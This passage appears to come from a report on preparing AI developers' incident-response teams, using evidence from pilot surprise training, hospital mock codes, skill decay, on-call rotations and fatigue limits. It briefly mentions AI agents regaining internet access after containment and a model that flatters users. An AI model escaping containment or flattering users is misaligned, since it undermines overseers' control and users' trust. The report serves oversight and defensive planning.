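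European rules let an airline replace the six-monthly checks with evidence-based training (EBT) if its regulator approves. An EBT session includes an evaluation, practice of set manoeuvres and training in realistic scenarios, so pilots still practise the old manoeuvres but spend less of the session on them. US airlines can volunteer for the Advanced Qualification Program, which has similar aims. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Michael Huerta of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, wanted all pilots to show their skills in "real scenarios" instead of a "highly choreographed event".

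The argument for EBT is that nobody can rehearse every possible failure of a modern aircraft. A 2017 study from the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, gave this as a reason for the growing use of competence-based training. It also found that nobody knew how widely airlines had adopted the latest methods. The argument is plausible, but it isn't evidence that pilots trained this way do better in an emergency. The best evidence on that comes from simulator experiments.

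### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

In an experiment published in 2013, NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested nine captains and nine first officers in a Boeing 747 simulator on three emergencies: a stall, an engine failure on take-off, and wind shear (a sudden change of wind) close to the ground. The pilots faced each emergency once as they knew it from training and once as it might happen on a real flight.

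All 18 pilots responded correctly to familiar versions of the emergencies, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. They often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies took an unfamiliar form. Their responses also varied much more, and some could not tell what kind of emergency they were in.

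Kinney criticises the design because the second pilot worked for the experimenters and acted only when asked, whereas real crews solve problems together. The experimenters also told participants that their personal skills were not being assessed, which may have made them try less hard. Both points make it risky to predict how often a real crew would fail. They are less convincing as explanations for the gap between the two conditions, because both had the same passive colleague and briefing. A more serious problem is that the unfamiliar versions may have been harder for reasons other than surprise.

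*An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* (Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 2014) describes a larger FAA experiment in which 45 pilots from nine airlines faced a surprise stall. The experimenters briefed them on the correct recovery, then told them to fly a practice approach to Washington's Reagan airport and expect to abandon the landing at 480 feet. At 2,100 feet, a tailwind rose to 74 knots within five seconds and stalled the aircraft.

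All 45 pilots recovered from the stall, but only 10 followed the whole procedure. Only 19 completed the most important step, keeping the nose down until the stall warning stopped. One pilot rolled the aircraft 90 degrees, and another lost nearly 1,700 feet after starting about 1,950 feet above the ground. Every pilot agreed that the stall had surprised them.

Surprise may not explain all of this. The procedure was fairly new, and many pilots also performed poorly in their first practice stall, when they knew what was coming. After training, the average pilot did well in a stall they expected. But the experiment had no group that faced the same tailwind with a warning, so it can't separate the effect of surprise from that of lack of practice.

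Kinney had students and private and commercial pilots each fly expected and unexpected versions of a stall and an engine failure. Both groups did worse when the event was unexpected, which supports Casner's result in a different population. More experienced participants did not perform significantly better, and participants with stronger physical reactions did not perform worse.

### Predictable and varied training compared

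These experiments show that surprise and unfamiliarity cause trouble, but not what kind of training would help. Annemarie Landman, who studies pilots' reactions to unexpected events, told PsyPost (2018) that it was still unclear whether instructors needed to surprise pilots or put them under stress. Later that year, she and her colleagues published a direct comparison of two training methods.

Researchers divided 20 airline pilots into two groups of ten, mostly at random, moving three people to balance experience. The simulator behaved like a light aircraft with two propellers. This model was largely unfamiliar to the pilots, although all but one had flown at least 25 hours in light aircraft with more than one piston engine. Each pilot flew 14 practice runs, about half an hour in total, with either an engine failure or a rudder failure.

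The predictable group practised one type of failure at a time, mostly in identical runs. Instructors told these pilots beforehand what would fail and how to respond. The varied group switched between types of failure after every two runs, and the wind, the timing and the side of the failure changed. Before the first run of each pair, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong, and they got the explanation afterwards.

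Both groups then faced a new problem at a different airport. The right engine lost most of its power during take-off, and the rudder lost most of its effect later in the flight. The pilots had practised each failure separately, but not the landing. If they flew too slowly with too much power on the good engine, the aircraft would roll and the controls could not stop it.

| Result in the final test | Varied training | Predictable training |
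|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at the critical speed | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Average time to name the rudder failure | 11 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Ease of understanding the events, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.10 |

Of the eight pilots in the predictable group who missed the runway, four lost control and four landed elsewhere. The rates of successful landing differed by 70 percentage points, but with so few pilots, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 27 to 87 points. The benefit is probably real, but its exact size is too uncertain to plan around.

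Two further tests help to explain the result. In one, the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a problem that neither group had practised, and the groups performed about equally well. In the other, a landing with an announced rudder failure, the groups handled the controls similarly. So the varied group had learned more about the particular problem it had practised, but did not seem to be better at flying or at coping with surprise in general.

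However, the pilots given varied training both saw more versions of each failure and had less warning of which one was coming, so the result doesn't show which change helped. Three of them lost control during practice and may have learned from the fright, but the difference in landings was still statistically significant without them. The final test took place in the same session as the training, so it didn't measure how pilots would do six months later.

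Later research supports the general idea but does not settle how large or lasting the benefit is. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) reviewed the field for the FAA in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* and judged a formal meta-analysis impossible. Another review, *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle and surprise*, recommends varied, unexpected scenarios but leaves open how much a pilot's experience matters. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) found that pilots who were more startled responded more slowly to a second task. This helps explain why emergencies go wrong, but the study did not compare training methods.

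### What predictable practice leaves out

Before pilots can carry out an emergency procedure, they have to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and choose the right procedure. If an instructor announces an engine failure, the pilot practises only choosing the procedure and carrying it out.

Crews' errors in airline accidents suggest that working out what is wrong is harder than carrying out the response. NASA (2015) classified 212 such errors. Pilots misunderstood or misjudged the situation in 50 of them and carried out a physical action badly in only 10. The sample contains only flights that ended in accidents, so it can't show how often pilots do either task correctly. The result is consistent with Casner's experiment, in which pilots could respond correctly once they knew what the problem was.

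In NASA's example of an engine fire, pilots have rehearsed the immediate steps and usually do them reliably. Practice prepares them less well for deciding what to do next, because that depends on the weather, the remaining fuel and the distance to an airport, and they have to work it out under stress.

In Landman's study, pilots who had varied training took longer to identify some faults during practice, as one would expect if they were learning to diagnose. But in the final test they were not significantly faster at identifying either failure. The difference for the rudder failure looks large but is based on only 12 correct answers. So their advantage may have come less from identifying the fault sooner than from understanding how it would affect the aircraft.

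### From the cockpit to an incident response team

Some pilot training is less useful to an AI developer's response team because a pilot may have only seconds to prevent a crash, while the team often has minutes or hours. Experiments that Kinney reviews found that a startling event can impair thinking for a few seconds to about a minute. That could be fatal at 2,000 feet, but it would have made little difference to the crew in the invented 02:40 example, which took 26 minutes to declare an incident.

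Airlines have developed training for that first minute. *Startle Effect Management* (Field, Boland and colleagues, 2018), by Dutch researchers and the airline KLM, describes a simple technique for crews to use after a shock. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researcher Gillen found that crews with targeted startle training did well in two different emergencies, and advised trainers to concentrate on the first 30 seconds. An AI developer would get more from practising what comes after those first moments.

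A wrong diagnosis can last much longer than the initial shock, as it did when Google's smart speakers failed. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to question the first explanation. A drill could give responders a convincing but false lead early and record when they abandon it.

Responders also work as a team, while Landman's pilots flew alone. NASA reports that people under acute stress share less information with teammates and often confuse their roles. Thirty of the 212 errors involved poor communication. Teammates can catch each other's mistakes, but they can also each hold part of the evidence and never compare it, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. Varied individual practice would not fix that, so some varied drills need to involve the whole on-shift crew.

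Practising diagnosis probably helps incident responders too, since diagnosis takes up even more of their job than of a pilot's, though the size of the benefit may differ. Responders can look up a procedure or phone a colleague, which should make poor training less harmful, but they also work on systems far less standardised than a Boeing 747.

### Varying the scenario and hiding the date

Drill planners can make a drill less predictable by changing the scenario or by hiding the date, and the two have different effects. The experiments with pilots mostly tested changes to the scenario. Every participant came to a simulator on an agreed day, awake and ready to fly. In Landman's experiment, the group given varied training even knew that each practice run would include a failure.

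| | Crew knows the date | Crew doesn't know the date |
|---|---|---|
| Crew knows the scenario | Practises the steps of the plan | Also tests whether people answer and can log in |
| Crew doesn't know the scenario | Practises recognising and diagnosing the problem | Tests diagnosis by whoever is on duty |

Deepwater Horizon's weekly fire drills were predictable in both timing and content, and holding them at random hours would have changed only the timing. A response team that gets the same stolen-password scenario at 3 a.m. every few months may become quick at logging in without getting better at recognising an unfamiliar problem.

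Changing the scenario also disrupts staff much less than hiding the date, because nobody has to be woken at night. An AI developer could hold varied drills every fortnight during the day and save unannounced night drills for checking that people respond and that their phones and permissions work. Some of the daytime scenarios should turn out to be harmless, as in the nuclear exercise cycle.

The variations also need to cover the kinds of problem responders could face. Landman's varied training did not help pilots with the unrelated airspeed fault, so a dozen drills about stolen passwords may not prepare responders for a model that flatters users.

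## Hospital resuscitation teams: skill loss, surprise drills and survival at night

When a hospital patient's heart stops, staff have to notice, call the resuscitation team and start cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which combines chest compressions with rescue breaths. Some patients also need an electric shock from a defibrillator. *Effects of deliberate practice at different training frequencies on long-term retention* estimates that about 290,000 of these arrests happen in American hospitals each year. Hospitals have recorded the hour and outcome of hundreds of thousands of cardiac arrests, so day crews can be compared with night crews, whereas disasters on airliners and oil rigs are too rare for that comparison.

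### Survival by hour and day

*Disparities in Survival After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest by Time of Day* (Aggou, Fyntanidou and colleagues, 2026) summarises an American study of 86,748 cardiac arrests in adults, which Peberdy and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2008. At night, staff restarted fewer hearts, fewer patients lived for another 24 hours, and patients had worse brain function afterwards.

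Robinson, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Risk-adjusted survival for adults following in-hospital cardiac arrest by day of week*, found the same pattern among 27,700 adults in 146 British hospitals. Half of the arrests happened between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. The researchers adjusted for each patient's age, time already spent in hospital, reason for admission, location and heart rhythm. After adjustment, the odds of leaving hospital alive were 0.58 times as high for arrests at night as for arrests during the day on weekdays. For arrests during the day at weekends, they were 0.72 times as high.

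The paper describes this as virtually half the chance of survival. The loss is large, but this description overstates it, because an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in chances. If 25 in every 100 weekday patients survived, an odds ratio of 0.58 would mean that about 16 in every 100 survived at night, and 0.72 would mean about 19 at weekends.

The gap has persisted even though hospitals have improved. *Trends in Survival After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Nights and Weekends* (Ofoma, Basnet and colleagues, 2018) covers 151,071 adults at 470 American hospitals from 2000 to 2014. Normal hours were weekdays from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m., and all other times were off-hours. The figures below are adjusted for differences between patients.

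| Outcome | Period | 2000 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived the resuscitation | Normal hours | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| | Off-hours | 46.9% | 68.2% |
| | Gap | 9.2 points | 2.8 points |
| Left hospital alive | Normal hours | 16.0% | 25.2% |
| | Off-hours | 11.9% | 21.9% |
| | Gap | 4.1 points | 3.3 points |

The second gap peaked at 5.3 points in 2009 but did not change statistically significantly over the whole period, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Patients less likely to survive in-hospital cardiac arrest on nights, weekends*.

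By 2014, off-hours teams were resuscitating patients almost as often as weekday teams. Judging by the table's figures, roughly two-thirds of the remaining survival gap came from patients who survived resuscitation but died before leaving hospital. Some of those deaths may still have resulted from a slow start to resuscitation, since a brain that has gone longer without oxygen is less likely to recover. Others may reflect the care patients received over the following days.

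In the days after containment, staff at AI developers also have to investigate, rebuild and restart. A drill that ends once the team has stopped the agent omits this work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet again within about a day of the company restarting its tests.

### Why survival is lower at night

Robinson and colleagues thought it unlikely that patients whose hearts stop at night are simply sicker, because arrests were about as common in each period and their model predicted similar survival from the patients' characteristics. But their data didn't include patients' other illnesses or diagnoses.

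Amaral and Cuthbertson (2016), in *Balancing quality of care and resource utilisation in acute care hospitals*, point out that some daytime arrests happen during planned operations, when the patient is fairly healthy and several staff are watching. Robinson and colleagues had checked for this by looking only at medical patients on ordinary wards. In this group, the weekend difference in restarting hearts disappeared, but survival to discharge remained lower at night and at weekends. So operations don't explain most of the gap, though illnesses missing from the data still could. Amaral and Cuthbertson mention a precedent in which patients who left intensive care at night seemed to do worse because of the hour, but researchers later found that orders to limit life support explained the difference.

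Late discovery may also help explain why fewer patients survive at night. A heart rhythm that a shock can correct may turn within minutes into one that it can't, and the second kind was more common at night in the British data. Nurses finding patients later would produce this pattern, although the body's daily cycle might also affect the rhythm. If late discovery is the reason, adjusting for rhythm removes some of the harm from the estimate, so the true effect of the hour is larger than the published figure.

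Staffing is the explanation hospitals can do most about. Peberdy told The Hospitalist that "hospitals simply do not run the same way at night", with fewer and perhaps less experienced staff. Doctors on night and weekend duty may also be covering patients they don't know well, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Despite Overall In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Survival Improvement, Lower Survival on Nights, Weekends* (2018). Fatigue may add to the problem, but these studies can't separate its effect from those of the other factors.

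Two studies from 2026 looked more closely at staffing. At the Greek hospital that Aggou and colleagues studied, a doctor was present at 27 per cent of weekend resuscitations, compared with 37 per cent on weekdays. The team took a median of three minutes to arrive in the afternoon and at night, compared with two minutes in the morning. Patients' odds of dying were about twice as high at weekends, even after adjustment for illness, staffing and response times, so the number of people in the room and how quickly they arrived don't seem to fully explain the difference. The hospital didn't record how senior the doctors were, and the estimates are imprecise because the study covered only 826 arrests.

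A Brazilian hospital sent the same specialist team to every cardiac arrest on its wards, day or night. In *Influence of day-night and weekday-weekend differences on rapid response team performance*, Fávero, Rischini and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference between day and night in how often the team restarted the heart, but it succeeded less often at weekends. More nurses were off sick at weekends, and the researchers suspect that the remaining nurses noticed arrests later. The sample of 387 patients is too small to rule out a night effect as large as the British one, so the result is only a hint that a consistent team helps.

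Aggou and colleagues also describe a South Korean hospital where the weekend effect shrank within a year after managers added staff and improved procedures. They mention an American hospital with a dedicated team and a study from Singapore that found no effect of timing. They warn that journals may be less likely to publish findings of no effect.

Hospital staffing can't be the only cause of lower survival at night, because the same gap exists outside hospitals. In a study of more than 874,000 American cardiac arrests outside hospital between 2013 and 2024, about 6.7 per cent of patients whose arrest happened at night survived with good brain function, compared with 9.3 per cent during the day (summarised by the Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation, 2026). This may be partly because nobody at home is awake to notice the arrest.

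Amaral and Cuthbertson argue that hiring more night staff would help only if they were near the ward, rested and as skilled as the day staff. Similar conditions apply when an AI developer adds engineers to its night rotation. An extra engineer is of little use if nobody has noticed the model's strange answers, or if the engineer can't tell whether the answers are dangerous.

### How fast skills fade

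Most hospital staff rarely perform CPR, so they lose the skill between courses. Psychologists have measured this kind of decay in many other tasks. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on what happens when people stop using what they have learned.

The loss of skill was close to zero immediately after training and reached 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores normally vary) after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person at that point would do worse than about 92 per cent of people who had just finished training. Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and accuracy declined more than speed. This is a concern for incident responders at AI developers, whose hardest tasks are diagnosis and judgement.

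*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) updates the estimate with 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without practice, people lost half of their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gain in speed after about 13 months. If responders' skills faded as fast as accuracy did, they would retain less than half the benefit of a yearly drill for nearly half the year.

The review covers skills that involve physical movement, so it is an uncertain guide to diagnosing a model. Its averages also combine very different tasks, and people who use a skill occasionally may lose it at a different rate from those who never use it. Even so, its results suggest that one drill a year is unlikely to keep a team ready.

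### How often to practise

The clearest evidence on how often to practise comes from a randomized trial, *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (Anderson and colleagues, 2019). The researchers assigned 167 people to practise CPR every one, three, six or 12 months. In each session, participants did up to three two-minute rounds of CPR with a coach advising them, on a manikin that measured their compressions, and stopped once they reached an "excellent" standard.

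The standard required at least 90 per cent of compressions to be 50 to 60 millimetres deep, at a rate of 100 to 120 a minute, and the chest to rise fully after each one. Everyone took the same test a year later.

| Practice interval | Reached the excellent standard after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Monthly practice was clearly better than any longer interval. Participants were randomly assigned to the intervals, so the difference is unlikely to come from keener people choosing to practise more. But the monthly group also did far more sessions in total, so it's unclear from the trial whether the same number of sessions would have worked as well at other intervals. The trial also measured compressions on a manikin, not patient survival.

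The choice between practising every three months and every six months may matter less. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills according to training*, found no significant difference between those intervals and suggested that practice every six months may be enough. Average overall scores were about 96 per cent for the three-month group and 95 per cent for the six-month group, which is so close to the maximum that there was little room for a difference to appear. Anderson's stricter test did leave room for one, and the three-month group still scored only five points higher than the six-month group.

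A review of retraining in CPR for children, *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, found no agreement on the best interval. Even two minutes of practice a month could help people keep their skills, but the review couldn't link this directly to patients' survival. Frequent sessions also cost more, and more people may drop out.

The American Heart Association promotes a compromise in which staff practise briefly at work every quarter instead of taking a course every couple of years. The association has an interest in the programme's success. In Anderson's trial, about three-quarters of the people who practised every quarter still missed the "excellent" standard after a year, though they did somewhat better than those who practised once a year.

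If responders at an AI developer spent a few minutes each month logging in and stopping a test agent, they would stay familiar with those steps, and full drills could concentrate on harder decisions.

### Surprise drills on real wards

Hospitals also rehearse whole resuscitations with a manikin on a working ward. They often call these exercises "mock codes", after "code", the hospital term for a resuscitation call. In many of them, team members don't find out that the patient is a manikin until they arrive.

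Such drills expose many faults. Hunt and colleagues used them in 2008 to study the first five minutes of emergencies in children. AHRQ PSNet's *Simulation of in-hospital pediatric medical emergencies and cardiopulmonary arrests* (2011) reports that the researchers found significant delays and departures from recommended care.

At a children's hospital in Palo Alto, California, the faults were often in the hospital rather than in anyone's medical skill:

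- The telephone operator didn't know which procedure to follow.
- Locked doors kept staff out of secure areas.
- Several teams arrived, and it was unclear who was in charge.
- Staff couldn't find equipment in the emergency trolley.

A classroom course would probably not have revealed any of the four. The locked doors closely resemble the analyst's problem in the invented 02:40 drill, where the analyst knew what to do but lacked permission.

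Drills can expose faults without making people respond faster the next time. After the Palo Alto hospital introduced monthly surprise drills and other training, its team gave two minutes of uninterrupted compressions in 37 per cent of real arrests where they were needed, up from 20 per cent. But the team didn't start compressions any sooner. It started within a minute in 86 per cent of cases before the programme and 79 per cent afterwards, a difference that could be chance. Trainers at another teaching hospital reported that even bimonthly drills revealed problems in the system without improving individual trainees.

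### Whether the drills save patients

Andreatta, Saxton and colleagues (2011), in *Simulation-based mock codes significantly correlate with improved pediatric patient cardiopulmonary arrest survival*, looked for a link between drills and survival at a university children's hospital. Over four years, the hospital called mock arrests at random times and increasingly often. Staff responded as they would to a real arrest, and instructors reviewed a recording with them straight afterwards. Survival after real arrests rose to about 50 per cent, from 33 per cent according to a later paper, and stayed there for three years. The correlation between the number of drills and survival was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

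Even a correlation that high is weak evidence of cause, because any two things that both rise over four years will correlate strongly. New equipment, better intensive care or a change in which children were admitted could also have raised survival over those years. Survival was improving across American hospitals too, though the adult figures from Ofoma and colleagues rose by only nine or ten points in 14 years, much less than this hospital gained in four.

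Survival at the Palo Alto hospital rose similarly, from 40 per cent before its programme to 61 per cent afterwards. But only 46 patients had an arrest in the later period, and the hospital had introduced new courses, equipment training and record forms along with the drills, so nobody can tell how much the drills contributed.

The largest study compares hospitals with each other instead of with their own past results. *Hospitals with More-active Participation in Conducting Standardized In-situ Mock Codes have Improved* (Josey, Smith and colleagues, 2018) covers 26 hospitals belonging to the American company Banner Health. The more active hospitals held a median of 17.6 mock cardiac arrests a year per 100 beds, and the others held 3.2. In 2017, 3,289 patients across the hospitals had a real arrest, and the survival rate was 42.8 per cent at the more active hospitals and 31.8 per cent at the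 others. Adjusting for how ill each hospital's patients were made almost no difference.

Josey and colleagues calculate that the gap represents 151 lives, but that assumes the drills caused all of it. Each hospital decided how many drills to hold, and one with enthusiastic managers and enough nurses might hold more drills and do many other things well too. The evidence against this explanation is that overall death rates were similar in the two groups, whereas a generally better hospital should have had fewer deaths of every kind.

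Two other details give reason to doubt the result. The active hospitals didn't do better at CPR or teamwork in the drills themselves. They delivered a simulated shock within two minutes more often, in 35 per cent of drills compared with 26 per cent at the other hospitals, but such a modest difference seems unlikely to raise survival by 11 points.

The gap was also suspiciously large in medium-sized hospitals, where survival was 63.7 per cent in the active group and 39.8 per cent in the other. National survival has levelled off at about 25 per cent, according to UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas. The study identified patients from diagnosis and procedure codes, so hospitals may have differed in the kinds of patient they counted. In small hospitals, the active group did slightly worse, but there were only 208 arrests, so the difference could be due to chance.

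All three results favour drills, and practice probably has some effect, but none of the studies assigned drills at random. Josey and colleagues call for a randomized trial. A hospital group could run one by drawing lots to decide which hospitals start a programme this year and which start next year, then comparing survival before the second group starts. A single AI developer has too few serious incidents for such a trial and would have to compare its crews on ordinary alerts.

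### Drills at night

Hospitals have a good reason to practise at night if survival is worst then. The Palo Alto hospital held its surprise drills only on weekdays between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., although about half of its real arrests happened outside those hours of the day. Its trainers argued that the core doctors and nurses worked both days and nights, and that the team's roles were the same at any hour. That argument is reasonable for individual skill, but it doesn't show whether a smaller night staff can find the equipment, open the doors and fill every role.

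Some hospitals do practise at night. *Senior Pediatric Residents as Teachers for an Innovative Multidisciplinary Mock Code Curriculum* (2011) describes a programme for 76 trainee doctors that added mock arrests, taught by senior trainees, to their existing block of night shifts. This is inexpensive because the participants are already awake and at work. A Brazilian children's hospital has also run surprise drills on several shifts.

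Neither programme provides evidence that night drills reduce deaths at night. Andreatta's drills came at random, but the published results from that programme and from Banner Health don't separate day from night. The hospital evidence does support the claims that patients do worse at night and that hospitals with more drills tend to have better survival, so it is sensible to guess that night drills would narrow the gap between day and night survival.

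### Harms and safeguards

A surprise drill takes nurses and doctors away from patients. Banner Health limited each mock arrest to five minutes, used whoever was available on the ward, and recorded the time of each important action on an electronic checklist. The checklist produced a timeline immediately, so staff didn't have to spend long reconstructing events in the discussion afterwards. Organisers can also ask the senior nurse beforehand whether it is safe to disturb the ward, and cancel if it isn't.

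The greater danger is that a real patient's heart stops while the team is busy with a manikin. Someone who knows about the drill has to watch for real calls and be able to release the team at once. The hospital must also keep practice drugs and equipment away from the ward's supplies, since an empty practice syringe in the emergency trolley could harm the next patient.

Surprise drills can distress people too. Staff may run to what they think is a dying child and then make mistakes in front of colleagues. Banner Health's discussion form assesses the team instead of ranking its members, which should make it easier to admit errors. Telling staff that drills will happen, but not when, keeps the surprise and makes them less likely to feel tricked. Using an empty bed, as the Brazilian hospital did, spares other patients from seeing a stranger apparently die beside them.

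Frequent drills may instead teach staff to assume that an alarm is only practice. Josey and colleagues don't report whether this happened or whether any drill delayed a real patient's care, so the benefits in their study can't be weighed against these possible harms.

The same confusion at an AI developer could lead responders to leave an agent running because they took a real alert for a drill, or to shut down a service that customers depend on because they took a drill for a real incident. To guard against both errors, responders could treat every alert as real until the evaluator gives an agreed code word. The evaluator would watch the company's real alerts throughout the drill and stop it if a serious one arrives.

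## How rotation schedules affect readiness

Even if a company drills regularly, some of its responders may never have led a drill, because each drill involves only the people on duty at the time. Adding people to the rotation gives each responder more time to recover between turns and makes the company less dependent on a few individuals, but it also gives each responder less practice.

### How much practice each person gets

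Suppose that eight people take weekly turns as incident commander, and that the company holds four drills a year on random dates. Assume too that nobody swaps weeks and that the dates are independent of each other. Each drill then has a 1 in 8 chance of falling in a particular person's week. The chance that this person leads no drill in a year is:

(7/8)⁴ = 0.586, or about 59%

In an average year, four or five of the eight commanders therefore lead no drill. If one drill in four is off-hours, each person leads an off-hours drill once in eight years on average. Someone who stays on the rotation for four years has a 59 per cent chance of never leading one.

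| People on the rotation | Weeks on call a year | Chance of leading no drill in a year | Average time between off-hours drills for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 32% | 4 years |
| 6 | 8.7 | 48% | 6 years |
| 8 | 6.5 | 59% | 8 years |
| 12 | 4.3 | 71% | 12 years |

Each person in a four-person rotation gets twice as much practice as in an eight-person rotation, but is on call for a quarter of the year. Google sets a minimum of eight people for a team at one site.

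One drill in four is also too few to hold off-hours, because a 40-hour working week covers 24 per cent of all hours. If incidents start at random times, about three in four will start outside working hours.

Many of the hours outside a 40-hour working week are fairly convenient for drills. If people sleep from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., they are asleep for 33 per cent of the week, and early mornings, evenings and weekend days make up another 43 per cent. A drill on a Saturday afternoon tests weekend staffing without interrupting anyone's sleep.

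### Scheduling drills by person

Planners can spread practice more evenly without holding more drills by choosing someone who hasn't led a drill recently, then picking a secret date in one of that person's on-call weeks. In a rotation of eight people, four drills a year would reach everyone in two years. If planners instead picked dates at random and tested whoever was on duty, reaching everyone would take about 22 drills on average, or more than five years, because many drills would fall to people who had already led one.

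Scheduling drills by person can't make up for having too few off-hours drills. With one a year, half of the team would still not have led one after four years. The company would need two a year for everyone to lead one in that time.

The method also makes drills more predictable. Someone who has just led a drill can relax, while the last person on the list knows they will lead the next one. Planners can reduce this problem by occasionally drawing a name from the whole rotation, including people who have had their turn.

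### Sudden waking

Training may help responders less when they have just woken up. Sleep inertia is the period after waking when people think, react and coordinate their movements less well than usual. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) reports that it typically passes within 30 minutes, though some studies have found effects for up to two hours. It is worse after too little sleep, on waking from deep sleep, and between about 3 and 5 a.m.

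Waking up can leave people's thinking greatly impaired at first. The University of Colorado Boulder described an experiment in which people's thinking was worse just after waking than after a long period without sleep.

In a more realistic test, researchers gave 20 junior reserve officers a written exercise about an enemy attack. They woke ten of them at 3 a.m., after less than three hours' sleep, and gave them 15 minutes to make a plan. The other ten slept until 7.30 and started an hour later. Halfway through, everyone received new information that required them to change tactics. Eight of the ten officers woken at night failed, compared with three of the others.

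The groups were so small that the difference in failures could be due to chance. But the officers woken at night were significantly worse at three specific skills, including separating relevant information from irrelevant. Their logical and highly trained skills held up. The experiment can't separate the effects of sudden waking, short sleep and the early hour, but an on-call responder may face all three at once.

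Harrison (2000) concluded that sleep-deprived people can still handle logical, rule-based tasks but struggle with unexpected events, changes of plan and communication. Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik tested naval officers in a simulator, both when rested and when sleep-deprived, and found that lack of sleep severely reduced their ability to foresee important problems.

A responder at an AI developer who has just been woken may remember how to cut off an agent's tools but misjudge whether to do it. OpenAI now gives responders 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false, which is about as long as sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, usually lasts. A company could let one person pause an agent alone but require a second person to agree to let it keep running.

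Kovac and colleagues also recommend checklists and double-checking. People judge their own impairment poorly, so a responder who feels alert still needs the second check. Thirty seconds of exercise doesn't restore clear thinking. In one home trial, special lights modestly improved people's alertness and memory after they woke at night but worsened their performance on a visual task. Few studies have tested whether any of these measures prevents mistakes at work.

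### On call at home

Being on call can disturb sleep even if the phone never rings. *The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners’ Sleep* attributes this to worry about missing a call and uncertainty about whether one will come and what the work will be. In a study described in *On-call work and health*, 198 American train engineers kept logs for two weeks and had more trouble falling and staying asleep when on call.

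Not knowing whether a call will come may contribute more to fatigue than the number of hours on call. Ziebertz, van Hooff and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship of On-Call Work with Fatigue*, surveyed 157 Dutch employees who took calls away from the workplace. Fatigue had no systematic link with how long they were on call, how many hours they worked or how often the phone rang. It was higher among people who found it stressful not to know whether they would be called. The survey took place at a single point in time, so tiredness may instead make people find on-call duty more stressful.

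Unannounced drills add to this uncertainty. A company could limit it by promising each person at most one night drill a year, which is easy to guarantee when planners schedule drills by person. Staff still wouldn't know the date, but they wouldn't have to worry about a second drill that year.

### Shorter shifts and heavier workloads

Shorter shifts seem likely to reduce fatigue. In an early hospital trial, trainee doctors made 36 per cent more serious errors when they frequently worked 24 hours or more than when they worked at most 16 hours at a time.

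Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, then tested a similar change in six American pediatric intensive care units. Each unit used both schedules, in random order. This time, doctors on the shorter shifts made serious errors more often, at 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0, even though they slept almost four more hours a week.

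Workload probably explains the rise in errors on the shorter shifts. Doctors had an average of 8.8 patients each on those shifts and 6.7 on the longer ones. Errors rose in the three units where doctors already had the most patients and fell in the unit where they had the fewest. The increase disappeared when Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for workload, but the result varied with the method of adjustment, so this explanation isn't certain. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts*, the earlier trial had kept workload constant.

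National surveys also support shorter shifts. Zona Medica's *Study finds that limiting resident-physician work hours improved patient safety outcomes* reports that trainee doctors' self-reported errors fell by more than a third under a 16-hour shift limit. But the surveys compared 2002–2007 with 2014–2017, and hospitals may have improved in other ways in between.

An AI developer could run into the same problem if it split its 24-hour duty into two 12-hour shifts without hiring anyone. On a team of eight, each person would be on duty every fourth week instead of every eighth, and the team would hand over 14 times a week instead of once.

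### The limits at nuclear plants

Part 26 of the federal nuclear regulations sets fixed limits on working time at American nuclear plants. eCFR's *Work hours* gives the main ones.

| Period | Limit |
|---|---|
| Any 24 hours | 16 hours of work |
| Any 48 hours | 26 hours of work |
| Any 7 days | 72 hours of work |
| Between work periods | 10-hour break, or 8 hours if a crew is changing schedule |
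| Any 9 days | At least one 34-hour break |
| Up to 6 weeks | Average of 54 hours a week, or a minimum number of days off |

The limits apply to people whose mistakes could quickly cause harm, such as operators, maintenance staff and guards. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* explains that the limits did not cover engineers because colleagues check their calculations. An incident commander who can restart a model without anyone's approval is more like an operator than one of those engineers.

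The work-hour limits don't apply during a declared emergency, according to the eCFR. Plants may also exclude unscheduled hours worked in an unannounced drill. This makes night drills easier to arrange, but losing sleep to a drill is just as tiring as losing it to a real incident.

An AI developer would do better to copy the breaks but not the exemption. If the hypothetical 02:40 drill had ended at 05:00 on a Tuesday, a 10-hour break would keep the responders off work until 15:00.

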